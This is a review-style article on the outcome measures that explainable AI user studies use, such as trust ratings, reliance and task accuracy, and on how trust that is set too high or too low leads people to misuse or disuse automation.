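# Outcome measures used to evaluate explanations in explainable AI studies

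## What an explanation study is and what it can measure

Explainable AI (XAI) means AI systems, and methods added to them, that give people reasons or details about how an output was produced. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, date the field to the 1980s at the latest and link its recent urgency to the spread of AI into high-stakes work such as healthcare and criminal justice. Many of the models used in such work are black boxes, which means nobody can tell from their internal numbers why they produced a given output. Developers add explanations to help people understand why.

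An explanation study is an experiment that tests whether explanations of an AI system's output help people. Researchers show people the output with an explanation attached and record what the explanation changes. The quantity they record is the outcome measure, such as a trust rating or the share of correct decisions. The choice of measure affects what a study can show. In an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no measurable difference to how often people overruled wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). A researcher who recorded only the first rate would have missed that people got no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

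### Four explanations of one refusal

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a simple case. A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank applies for a loan, and a model that looks only at age, income and account balance turns the application down. The bank could explain this in several ways. With invented details, the four most relevant to user studies might look like this:

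| Type of explanation | What the applicant might see |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | A bar chart in which the account balance pulls the score down a lot, the income pulls it down a little and the age pushes it up slightly |
| Example-based | Three earlier applicants with similar ages, incomes and balances, all refused |
| Counterfactual | "With an account balance of $9,000 you would have got the loan." |
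| Free-text | "Your income would cover the repayments, but $4,000 leaves little in reserve if you lost your job." |

Two reviews found that feature-based explanations are the most common type in user studies: *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), which covered 65 studies, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which covered 97 papers. In a typical example from *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants read that an AI had given Emily a score of 36 and declined her application for a higher credit limit. They also saw a chart of how each factor in her profile had contributed to the score. For an image, the equivalent is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction.

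A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to the outcome the person wanted. This type goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. There may be several such changes, and people can infer more from one than it supports. An applicant who hears that $9,000 would have been enough will probably assume that $12,000 would be too, but with a complex model that may not be true.

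Free text carries a different risk, because a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The sentence in the table mentions losing a job, which is not one of the model's three inputs. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and a reader usually cannot check it.

All four examples are local explanations, which concern a single decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance by ranking the features it uses most across all applicants. An explanation's type is separate from its format, since a counterfactual can be a sentence, a table or a picture. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) therefore varied type and format separately, so that the effect of a good chart would not be mistaken for the effect of the explanation type.

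### The standard experiment

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran an experiment with all the usual parts. They recruited 623 people without medical training and asked them to look at photographs of skin and say whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Every participant judged 12 photographs, with and without the AI's advice. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten of them, which gave everybody the same number of errors to catch (though only two each). They assigned participants at random to one of four versions of the advice:

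- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- the prediction with a heat map
- the prediction with similar images that carried the same label
- the prediction with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of 2023

The main outcome was accuracy, the share of photographs people got right. It rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

Participants who got the written explanation gained 7.7 percentage points over their unaided accuracy, while those who got only the prediction gained 4.8 points. The explanation therefore accounts for at most 2.9 points of the rise, and the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant. A comparison with no AI measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, so a study needs a group that sees the advice alone to separate the two.

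Correcting for the effect of the bare prediction can even change the sign of an explanation's measured effect. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Compared with no AI, the bare prediction raised the accuracy of their first answer by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, so the explanation did about 8 points worse than the prediction alone. Zewe reported for MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That ranking is uncertain, since the preprint's 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

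The same pattern appears when many experiments are pooled. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies using the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. People with AI advice and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52, a moderate effect, and people with AI advice alone by 0.09. The review excluded 82 of the 235 reports that had passed the first screening because they had no control group of either kind.

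A group without AI is still useful because it shows whether the advice helps at all. *Engaging with AI* (2025) took each participant through all three situations in turn. People first chose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, then saw which meal the AI recommended, then saw an explanation and could change their minds. This design needs fewer participants than separate groups would, but people saw the explanation when they were looking at the same two meals for the third time, and some would have changed their minds even without it.

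In a within-subjects design, each person goes through several conditions. Around 30% of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed use this design, slightly over 55% are between-subjects, with one condition per person, and the rest mix the two. Within-subjects designs are popular where participants are scarce. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists whose average accuracy was 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Because the same people worked under both conditions, the study could also measure individual changes. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

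### Advice after a first answer, or from the start

Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. In a two-step protocol, which decision researchers call the judge-advisor system, people decide alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their decision. In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction about them and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and have to identify the features it highlighted to show that they read it. They then predict and rate their confidence again. Comparing the two predictions shows whether a participant's answer changed after the advice, and most formulas for reliance start from that pair.

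In a one-step, or concurrent, protocol, participants see the AI's advice from the start, as they would in many real products. This makes agreement ambiguous, because a participant who gives the AI's answer may have taken its advice or may have given that answer anyway. Researchers then need a separate group without AI to estimate what people would have answered unaided. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists two further arrangements, advice on demand and advice after a delay.

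Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice can change how they treat that advice, though. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared concurrent advice with ways of holding it back. Holding it back could reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), but it made under-reliance (rejecting right advice, or never seeing it) more likely, and overall performance was the same. Xu and colleagues saw a similar tendency. When the AI's suggestion came first, the share of lay participants who were right only where the AI was right rose by 8.4 points on average, although the increase was not significant after statistical controls. So a reliance figure from a two-step experiment may not hold for a product that shows its advice immediately.

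### What people say and what they do

Subjective measures record what people say about themselves or the system, usually as ratings, while objective measures record their behaviour or performance, such as accuracy, decision time or where they look. Both kinds can produce numbers. A trust score of 5.8 out of 7 is subjective, like a remark in an interview, because it records what the participant said.

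A researcher can measure perceived understanding by asking people how much they agree with "I understand this decision algorithm", and actual understanding by asking them to predict the model's output for a new case. Rong and colleagues report that the two often do not match.

Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice, which people can do without trusting it, for instance because they have no time to check. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. The literature does not always separate the two terms. Rong and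 colleagues, for example, classify the rate at which people agree with a model as "observed trust", but agreement rates record behaviour and so belong under reliance.

Most subjective measures are questionnaires. A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have tested to see whether it measures the intended attitude and does so consistently. Typically, they give the questions to a large sample and check that answers to items about the same attitude correlate. They also check that the total score correlates with the measures it should, and that it does not simply duplicate a related attitude such as liking. A single home-made item like "I trust the system's recommendation" has not been tested this way. One participant may take it to be about accuracy and another about the company's motives, and researchers cannot tell from the average how participants interpreted it.

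Mangold and colleagues warn that without validation, a study may not measure the attitude it names, and that its results become hard to compare with those of other studies. Validation is also specific to a purpose. They point out that the User Experience Questionnaire, an established instrument, was built for whole products, so using it to rate an explanation is partly untested.

### Real users, stand-ins, or nobody

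All the measures so far need human participants, but only about 20% of XAI evaluations involve them, according to Rong and colleagues. Researchers usually sort evaluations into the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

At the application-grounded level, real users do the real task with the system, as when doctors use it to make diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, and they want the AI's explanations compared with ones people write for each other. Studies at this level give the most direct evidence and cost the most.

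At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simplified version of the real task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. They might also pick the better of two explanations, as in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), where participants went through 32 loan decisions and chose the feedback that would be more useful to the customer. Asking people to choose is cheap and quick, but it measures what they think would be useful, and they may be wrong.

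Evaluation at the functionally-grounded level involves no people. It uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. Kenny and colleagues argue that current practice is far from that. They write that developers often tune counterfactuals to change as few features as possible, and that the results often fail to suggest anything a person could act on.

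Kenny and colleagues' own proposal blurs the distinction between the bottom two levels. They replaced the participants in adaptations of five published human studies with 14 AI models that handle text and images, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. In the study on improving a classifier, the rankings from 12 of the 14 models agreed positively with the human ranking, but the agreement was clearly above zero for only five. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such models to complement user testing, not to replace it.

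The levels determine who takes part, but researchers running a study with participants must also choose whether to measure the whole system, the explanation or the user. Mangold and colleagues divide the whole system into a core system, which does the work (scoring a loan application, for example), and the explanation attached to it. Answers to a question about satisfaction with the system therefore reflect the quality of the predictions and the screen layout as well as the explanation. A question meant to measure the explanation has to name it. Otherwise, Mangold and colleagues warn, people can like a system and perform well with it without knowing how it works, and nobody notices that the explanation was redundant.

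User measures cover what people bring to the study, such as expertise or prior trust in AI, and what they do during it. Xu and colleagues recorded participants' accuracy with the system, had three dermatologists score the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and gave participants validated questionnaires on critical thinking and open-mindedness. They also examined who deferred to the AI. Lay participants who were right only when the AI was right had an accuracy of 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others. This suggests that people with more to gain from the AI's advice were also less likely to notice when it was wrong.

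## Which outcomes studies measure and why trust leads

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI report no study with people, so the question of which outcome to measure never arises. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, with a librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three readers scored each of the 253 and found a human study in 128, which is 0.7% of all the papers. Of the rest, 109 had no human study and 16 were off topic.

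Some of the 109 papers presented a method as explainable by design and seemed to treat that as a reason not to test it. Others compared a method's output with labels that people had written earlier, without showing the explanations to anyone.

The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. A paper got into the group of 253 only if "human" or "user" came just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list left out "study" and "participants", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" would not have qualified on those words. Other reviewers have found almost as many user studies in much narrower searches. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers in nine conferences over five years, and Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori (2024), in *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, selected 101 studies from 2018 to 2023. Scopus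 as a whole is unlikely to hold only 128 for a decade. Suh and colleagues accept that their search needs refining, but note that even if the real number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

Reviews of smaller sets of papers give even higher shares, such as the 20% that Rong and colleagues report. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error), eight of which included tests with users. Mangold and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies of explainable robots and software agents, 59% of which had a user evaluation. The share depends heavily on which papers a reviewer starts from, and 0.7% is a lower bound.

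Many of the 128 human studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What the user studies measure

Mangold and colleagues show what researchers record when they do involve people. In January 2024 they searched the full text of papers in the ACM and IEEE libraries, two of the main collections of computing research. The search returned 452 papers, and they kept the 65 that tested an XAI system on users and described their measures clearly enough to classify. They then sorted the measures into groups and counted the papers that used each one:

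| Group | Measures, with the number of papers out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Affection (feelings towards the system) | Trust 31, satisfaction 15 |
| Cognition | Understandability 19, mental model 8, task load 8 |
| Usability | Usefulness 20, ease of use 18, effectiveness 15, intention to use 13, efficiency 5 |
| Interpretability | Transparency 7 |
| The explanation | Usefulness of the explanation 18, satisfaction with the explanation 15 |
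| The user | Behaviour 14, task performance 13 |

Trust comes first by a wide margin. It appears in 48% of the papers, against 31% for usefulness. More than twice as many papers measured whether people trusted the system as measured how well they did with it. (Researchers recorded participants' expertise in the subject more often still, in 35 papers, but that describes who took part and not what an explanation changed.)

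Several of the measures are more subjective than their names suggest. "Effectiveness" means how well people think the system performs, and "efficiency" means how much time or effort they think it saves them. "Transparency" means how clearly they feel they can see the link between the inputs and the decision. A mental model is a person's idea of how the system behaves, which researchers might test by asking participants to explain the algorithm. Nearly everything in the table is a rating or an opinion, except for the mental model measure, the two user measures and some of the trust studies.

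Participants saw some kind of explanation in all 65 papers, but were asked whether it was useful or satisfying in only 26.

The table also omits many concepts because Mangold and colleagues counted only those used in at least five papers. Their list of exclusions has more than 60 entries, including fairness, persuasiveness and willingness to pay.

### Whether other reviews agree

This review may exaggerate trust's lead for two reasons. The first is its search, which required every paper to contain at least one of the terms "cognitive load", "trust" and "engagement" and so could have filled the sample with trust studies. The effect was probably small, though, because the search covered the full text, and a paper on explainable AI is likely to mention trust somewhere even if the researchers never measured it. "Cognitive load" was in the same list, yet only eight papers measured task load. The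 search also required a phrase such as "user experience" or "usability testing", which if anything favoured usability.

Trust also leads because Mangold and colleagues define it broadly, as "users' reliance that the system and its output is accurate". They merged trust and reliance because papers used the words for similar things, so a study that recorded only whether people followed a recommendation could count as a trust study. But the 31 trust papers contained 28 trust questionnaires. If each came from a different paper, only three papers measured trust through interviews or behaviour alone, and trust would still be well ahead of usefulness without them.

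*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is a better test because its search terms did not include trust. It searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, using only words for AI and words for explanation, and then followed citations to find more experiments. The review covers 107 experiments published up to May 2025 and counted trust in 51 of them, again 48%.

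The same review arranges the measures in a chain, using a model from psychology called stimulus-organism-response-consequences. The stimulus is the explanation. The organism stage covers what happens in the person's mind, such as trust, understanding or mental effort. The response is what the person does or intends to do, such as accepting the advice, and the consequences are results such as accuracy and time taken. Suppose a doctor sees a heat map over a scan, finds it convincing, accepts the AI's diagnosis and treats the wrong illness. A researcher who collected only a trust rating would see the doctor's confidence in the system but miss the wrong treatment.

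Fewer experiments measured the outcomes towards the end of that chain. After trust, the most often measured outcomes were acceptance of the AI's advice (37 experiments) and task performance (35). Only seven experiments measured whether people noticed the AI's errors.

Trust leads less clearly in the overview by Rong and colleagues, who also searched without the word "trust". It is the largest single entry, with 31 of 97 papers, but they divide other outcomes more finely. They split understanding into perceived understanding, actual understanding and understanding of the explanation itself, which together cover 44 papers. Their usability group, which ranges from workload to spotting a model's undesired behaviour, covers 48.

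| Outcome | Mangold and colleagues (65 papers) | Rong and colleagues (97 papers) | *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (107 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 (48%) | 31 (32%) | 51 (48%) |
| Following the AI's advice | Counted under trust | Counted under trust | 37 (35%) |
| Understanding | 19 (29%), perceived only | 44 (45%) | 19 (18%), of the AI system |
| Task performance | 13 (20%) | 20 (21%) | 35 (33%) |
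| Mental effort | 8 (12%) | 5 (5%) | 15 (14%) |

Trust is the most common single measure in all three reviews, but no more than half of the studies in any of them measure it, and it can rank third when the other outcomes are grouped into broad categories. The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than three separate counts would be because they share some studies, such as a 2020 experiment by Yang and colleagues on visual explanations and trust. The review of 107 experiments also uses a broad trust category that includes credibility and some measures of reliance, although it counts acceptance of advice separately.

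Reviewers have no standard set of categories because the studies differ so much. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found that researchers had evaluated 30 different things across 73 papers. Only 19 of the papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample.

The outcomes a review reports also depend on the field it covers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers studies of how people use AI advice in decisions, where accuracy and over-reliance are standard measures and trust is a common questionnaire item. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists only two studies that measured reliance.

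### Why researchers measure trust so often

None of these reviews involved asking researchers why they chose trust, so any account of why it is measured most often is partly inference. Some of the proposed reasons have better evidence than others.

The best-documented influence on XAI's focus on trust is older research on how people use automatic machinery. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of trust in AI published between January 2023 and June 2025. The definition these studies cited most often was that of trust as an attitude under uncertainty, which comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation. Mangold and colleagues also quote this definition. The second most cited definition came from organisational psychology. Rong and colleagues report that when XAI researchers use an established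 trust questionnaire, they most often choose one written for automation.

The reviews show that XAI researchers borrowed both a definition of trust and a questionnaire. It is reasonable to infer that this made trust an easy outcome to choose, particularly in a field with little theory of its own. *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026) reviewed 44 studies in response to that lack of theory. However, 12 of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed did not define trust.

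Mangold and colleagues credit the concept of XAI to the US military's research agency, DARPA, whose programme aimed to create techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This aim may have influenced what researchers measure, but that is an inference, and it cannot fully explain why trust leads. DARPA listed understanding before trust, yet in two of the three reviews fewer studies measured understanding than trust. Researchers were also interested in trust before the programme began. In 2007, for instance, Wang and Benbasat published a study of how explanations from online shopping assistants affected people's trust in them. DARPA also asked for appropriate trust, whereas a rating of how much people trust a system does not show whether the system deserved it.

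Mangold and colleagues suggest that researchers measure trust because badly calibrated trust can lead people to misuse a system or stop using it, which is serious where the risks are high. They do not test this, but Rong and colleagues provide some support, since they found that later research building on trust studies often concerns medicine and transport.

The danger of misplaced trust explains why trust seems important better than it explains why so many researchers only ask participants to rate it. In the sample of 65 papers, the largest category was consumer and lifestyle applications, such as fitness and navigation apps, with nine papers, while healthcare and entertainment had eight each. Many of the 107 experiments used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of a working AI, so participants who trusted it wrongly may have had little to lose. A researcher worried about misplaced trust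 would also want to know whether people follow wrong advice, but few of the experiments measured whether people caught the AI's errors.

**General interest in trust.** Mangold and colleagues also suggest that researchers include trust because interest in it has grown across the wider literature, and they cite a survey of 24 years of research on trust in AI. Trust has been a theme in XAI for a long time. The 2016 paper on LIME, a popular method for showing which features mattered to a prediction, was titled "Why should I trust you?". But it is hard to tell how far general interest in trust led researchers to measure it, because studies of explanations are part of the literature on trust in AI and contribute to its growth.

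Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it, seven combined such questions with another method, and two used behaviour alone. Rong and colleagues found five papers in which researchers asked people to rate a single statement about trust. Such a rating takes seconds and fits at the end of almost any experiment. Measuring appropriate reliance takes more work, because researchers need cases in which they know whether the AI is right, including enough where it is wrong to see how people respond.

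No review shows that researchers chose to measure trust because it is easy to ask about, so this reason is also an inference, and it explains only part of the pattern. It can explain why researchers ask about trust instead of observing behaviour, but questions about satisfaction or usefulness are just as easy to ask, and researchers ask them less often. The preference for trust over other ratings most likely comes from the ready-made definitions and questionnaires in automation research.

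Relying on an easily collected rating can do harm because it often does not predict the other outcomes. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related but not interchangeable. It cites research in which people preferred and trusted one decision-support interface even though they performed worse with it than with the alternative.

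## How wrongly calibrated trust leads to misuse and disuse

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley defined them in 1997, along with two related terms:

- Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions.
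- Disuse is neglecting automation or using it less than one should.
- Abuse is automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. Designers and managers are responsible for it, not operators.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They say these often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly on 1% of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 is a real fault, 10,000 readings produce about ten true alarms and a hundred false ones. The alarm is accurate by most standards, but an operator who checks each time it sounds will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven and may stop checking.

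Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. A manager who automates most of a job and leaves the operator to watch a screen makes poor monitoring likely, regardless of what the operator thinks of the machine.

### From belief to reliance

*Trust in automation*, the 2004 review by Lee and See that gave XAI its most cited definition of trust, describes how trust leads to misuse and disuse. People form beliefs about a system from their own experience, its reputation and what its display shows. Those beliefs lead to trust, which, along with other factors such as how busy people are, shapes whether they intend to rely on the system. They then act on that intention if circumstances allow. A doctor might believe that an AI reads scans well, trust it and intend to consult it, but not do so because it takes four minutes to load.

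How much people rely on a system also affects how much they trust it. People who do not use a system see little of how it behaves, so their distrust tends to persist. Those who trust it highly may check it less often, so their trust can keep growing even when it makes occasional mistakes.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with two accidents. In one, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. In the other, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the shipping line, an antenna cable worked loose 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The satellite navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position, and the autopilot, which could not detect the switch, stopped correcting for wind and current. When the ship ran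 aground, it was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers could have brought. Lee and See also quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from these cues. Automation had removed the evidence the operator's beliefs depended on.

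### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust with three properties, one of which is calibration, or how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. If the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 60% and the user's trust dropped by only one point on a ten-point scale, resolution would be poor.

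Trust is specific when it attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. With high functional specificity, a doctor might trust an AI to find fractures but not tumours. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, including those caused by the situation, such as a blurred scan. Trust need not collapse after every mistake, however. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust fell significantly after they saw an error, although the system was still performing within its expected range.

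An invented example shows why calibration alone is not enough. An AI that reads scans is right on 95% of common conditions and 60% of rare ones, while a doctor working alone is right on 80% of both. Of 1,000 scans, 900 show common conditions and 100 show rare ones. The table shows how many scans the doctor would get right, on average, for each of four ways of using the AI.

| When the doctor follows the AI | Common (900) | Rare (100) | All (1,000) |
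|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Always | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| On nine scans in ten, chosen at random | 842 | 62 | 904 |
| On common conditions only | 855 | 80 | 935 |

The AI's overall accuracy is 91.5%, so a doctor who rates her trust in it at 92 out of 100 looks almost perfectly calibrated. But if she applies that trust to every scan and always follows the AI, which is misuse, she gets 60 of the rare conditions right when she would have got 80 right alone. If the AI's failures on rare conditions lead her to stop using it, which is disuse, she gets those 80 right but gets 135 fewer of the common conditions right than she would have by following it.

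Whether wrongly calibrated trust leads to misuse or disuse depends on the mix of cases. In a specialist hospital where half the scans show rare conditions, the AI's overall accuracy would be 77.5%, slightly worse than the doctor's. A doctor who knew this and had the same level of trust in the AI for every scan would ignore it and get 80% of common conditions right instead of 95%.

The average rate of reliance can be misleading in the same way. A doctor who follows the AI on a random 90% of scans relies on it as often as one who follows it only on common conditions, but gets about 31 more scans wrong.

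This assumes that the doctor can tell a common condition from a rare one before she decides. If she cannot, always following the AI is the best she can do, and calling her errors misuse would be harsh. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring the better result, and disuse as the reverse. By that definition, accepting one of the AI's 45 wrong answers on common conditions is not misuse either, because following the AI still gave her a better chance of being right. Many XAI studies apply a stricter standard and count every accepted error as over-reliance.

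In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each saw 15 predictions from a skin-cancer AI, with a heat map and a score for how reliable each prediction was. Their average trust was 70 out of 100, which did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions they had seen. But the researchers suspect this match was a coincidence, and they found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants did not find out the correct diagnoses, however, so they had little to learn from.

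### Where an explanation enters the chain

Lee and See write that trust depends on information about a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation of an output mostly describes process. It therefore first affects what people believe about the system, and it can improve a decision only if people read it, understand it and learn something from it about whether the output is right.

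Users often do not read an AI's explanations. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, asked 16 doctors and pharmacists from UK cancer departments to think aloud while using a mock-up of a prescription-checking AI. Each clinician accepted or rejected ten recommendations, some of them wrong, which came with five types of explanation. Some clinicians skipped explanations because they were not curious, or because the explanation looked long, repeated what they knew, held up the task or lacked clinical context. One said they were "not really interested in reading the explanation" because they did not expect to learn anything new.

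Other clinicians read the explanations but misunderstood them, picked out whatever supported their first opinion, or overestimated how well they understood the AI. Some grew used to the explanations and stopped looking closely, while others doubted that the explanations were valid. The study shows how explanations can fail but not how often, because Naiseh and colleagues did not compare these clinicians with a group that had no explanations.

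An explanation can also reassure people whether or not the AI is right. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies, including the one by Naiseh and colleagues. Explanations increased trust in five studies, and in two they could raise or lower it depending on the explanation. The other three found no effect or reached no clear result.

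The five increases in trust cannot be counted as successes, because none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was warranted. In one study, explanations made 41 clinicians who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations, but did not help them identify the wrong ones. In another, doctors without specialist training in radiology read X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with marks on the image, but their confidence in their diagnoses did not change. The evidence is also weak, because Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in every study, and one study had only two physicians.

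*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that suggests why explanations reassure people. Participants took the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI was competent instead of judging each explanation on its content.

An explanation is most useful when it shows that the AI may be wrong in a particular case, for instance when a heat map highlights a ruler next to a mole instead of the mole. Specific explanations seem to do this better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, found that explanations citing evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

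### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

If an explanation works by changing trust, its effect should depend on how much trust a person already has. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a two-step protocol, with advice and a confidence figure from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

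The researchers first examined how trust related to reliance when doctors had no explanations. Where doctors had initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first never saw an explanation, the second always saw a short text supporting the AI's answer, and the third saw that text only when a participant's last trust rating was 4 or lower. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

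When their trust was low, people who saw explanations only at those moments rejected correct advice 13–31% less often than people who saw none, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. Their final accuracy was 10–19% higher. Most of these differences were statistically significant. The explanations did more than make people agree with the AI, because the combined rate of rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice was 9–38% lower.

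Always showing the explanation did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that these participants saw many misleading explanations and stopped believing them.

When participants' trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason showed them a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Participants accepted wrong advice 10–23% less often than without it, and their accuracy rose by 8–20%. The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. When trust was very low or very high, participants were right 67.8% of the time with adapted explanations and 58.4% without them.

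Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, and in a separate experiment a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The method would also be hard to use in practice. Few workplaces can tell people the right answer after every decision or ask them to rate their trust each time, and attempts to infer trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI worked poorly.

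The experiments also responded to whether trust was high or low, not whether it was misplaced. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may be reasonable if the AI is much more accurate than the user.

### Other causes of misuse and disuse

In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors' trust was linked to their mistakes, but this does not show that trust caused the mistakes. A doctor who is unsure of her own diagnosis might both trust the AI more and accept more of its errors. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and several other factors can produce the same behaviour.

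Lee and See describe experiments in which people who monitored very reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. The busy operators may have trusted the automation too much, but they may also have divided their attention sensibly, given how rarely it failed. In another experiment, people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. If a trusting disposition caused misuse, the high scorers should have detected fewer. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, identifies mental load and the risk of the task as the most consistent influences on how clinicians act on their trust.

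People can judge a system correctly and still reject it because they overrate themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues describe studies in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a soldier was hiding there. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct decision. Among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own. When the researchers asked for reasons in one of these experiments, only 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. People may not know their own reasons, but these answers give little support to the idea that distrust explains most disuse.

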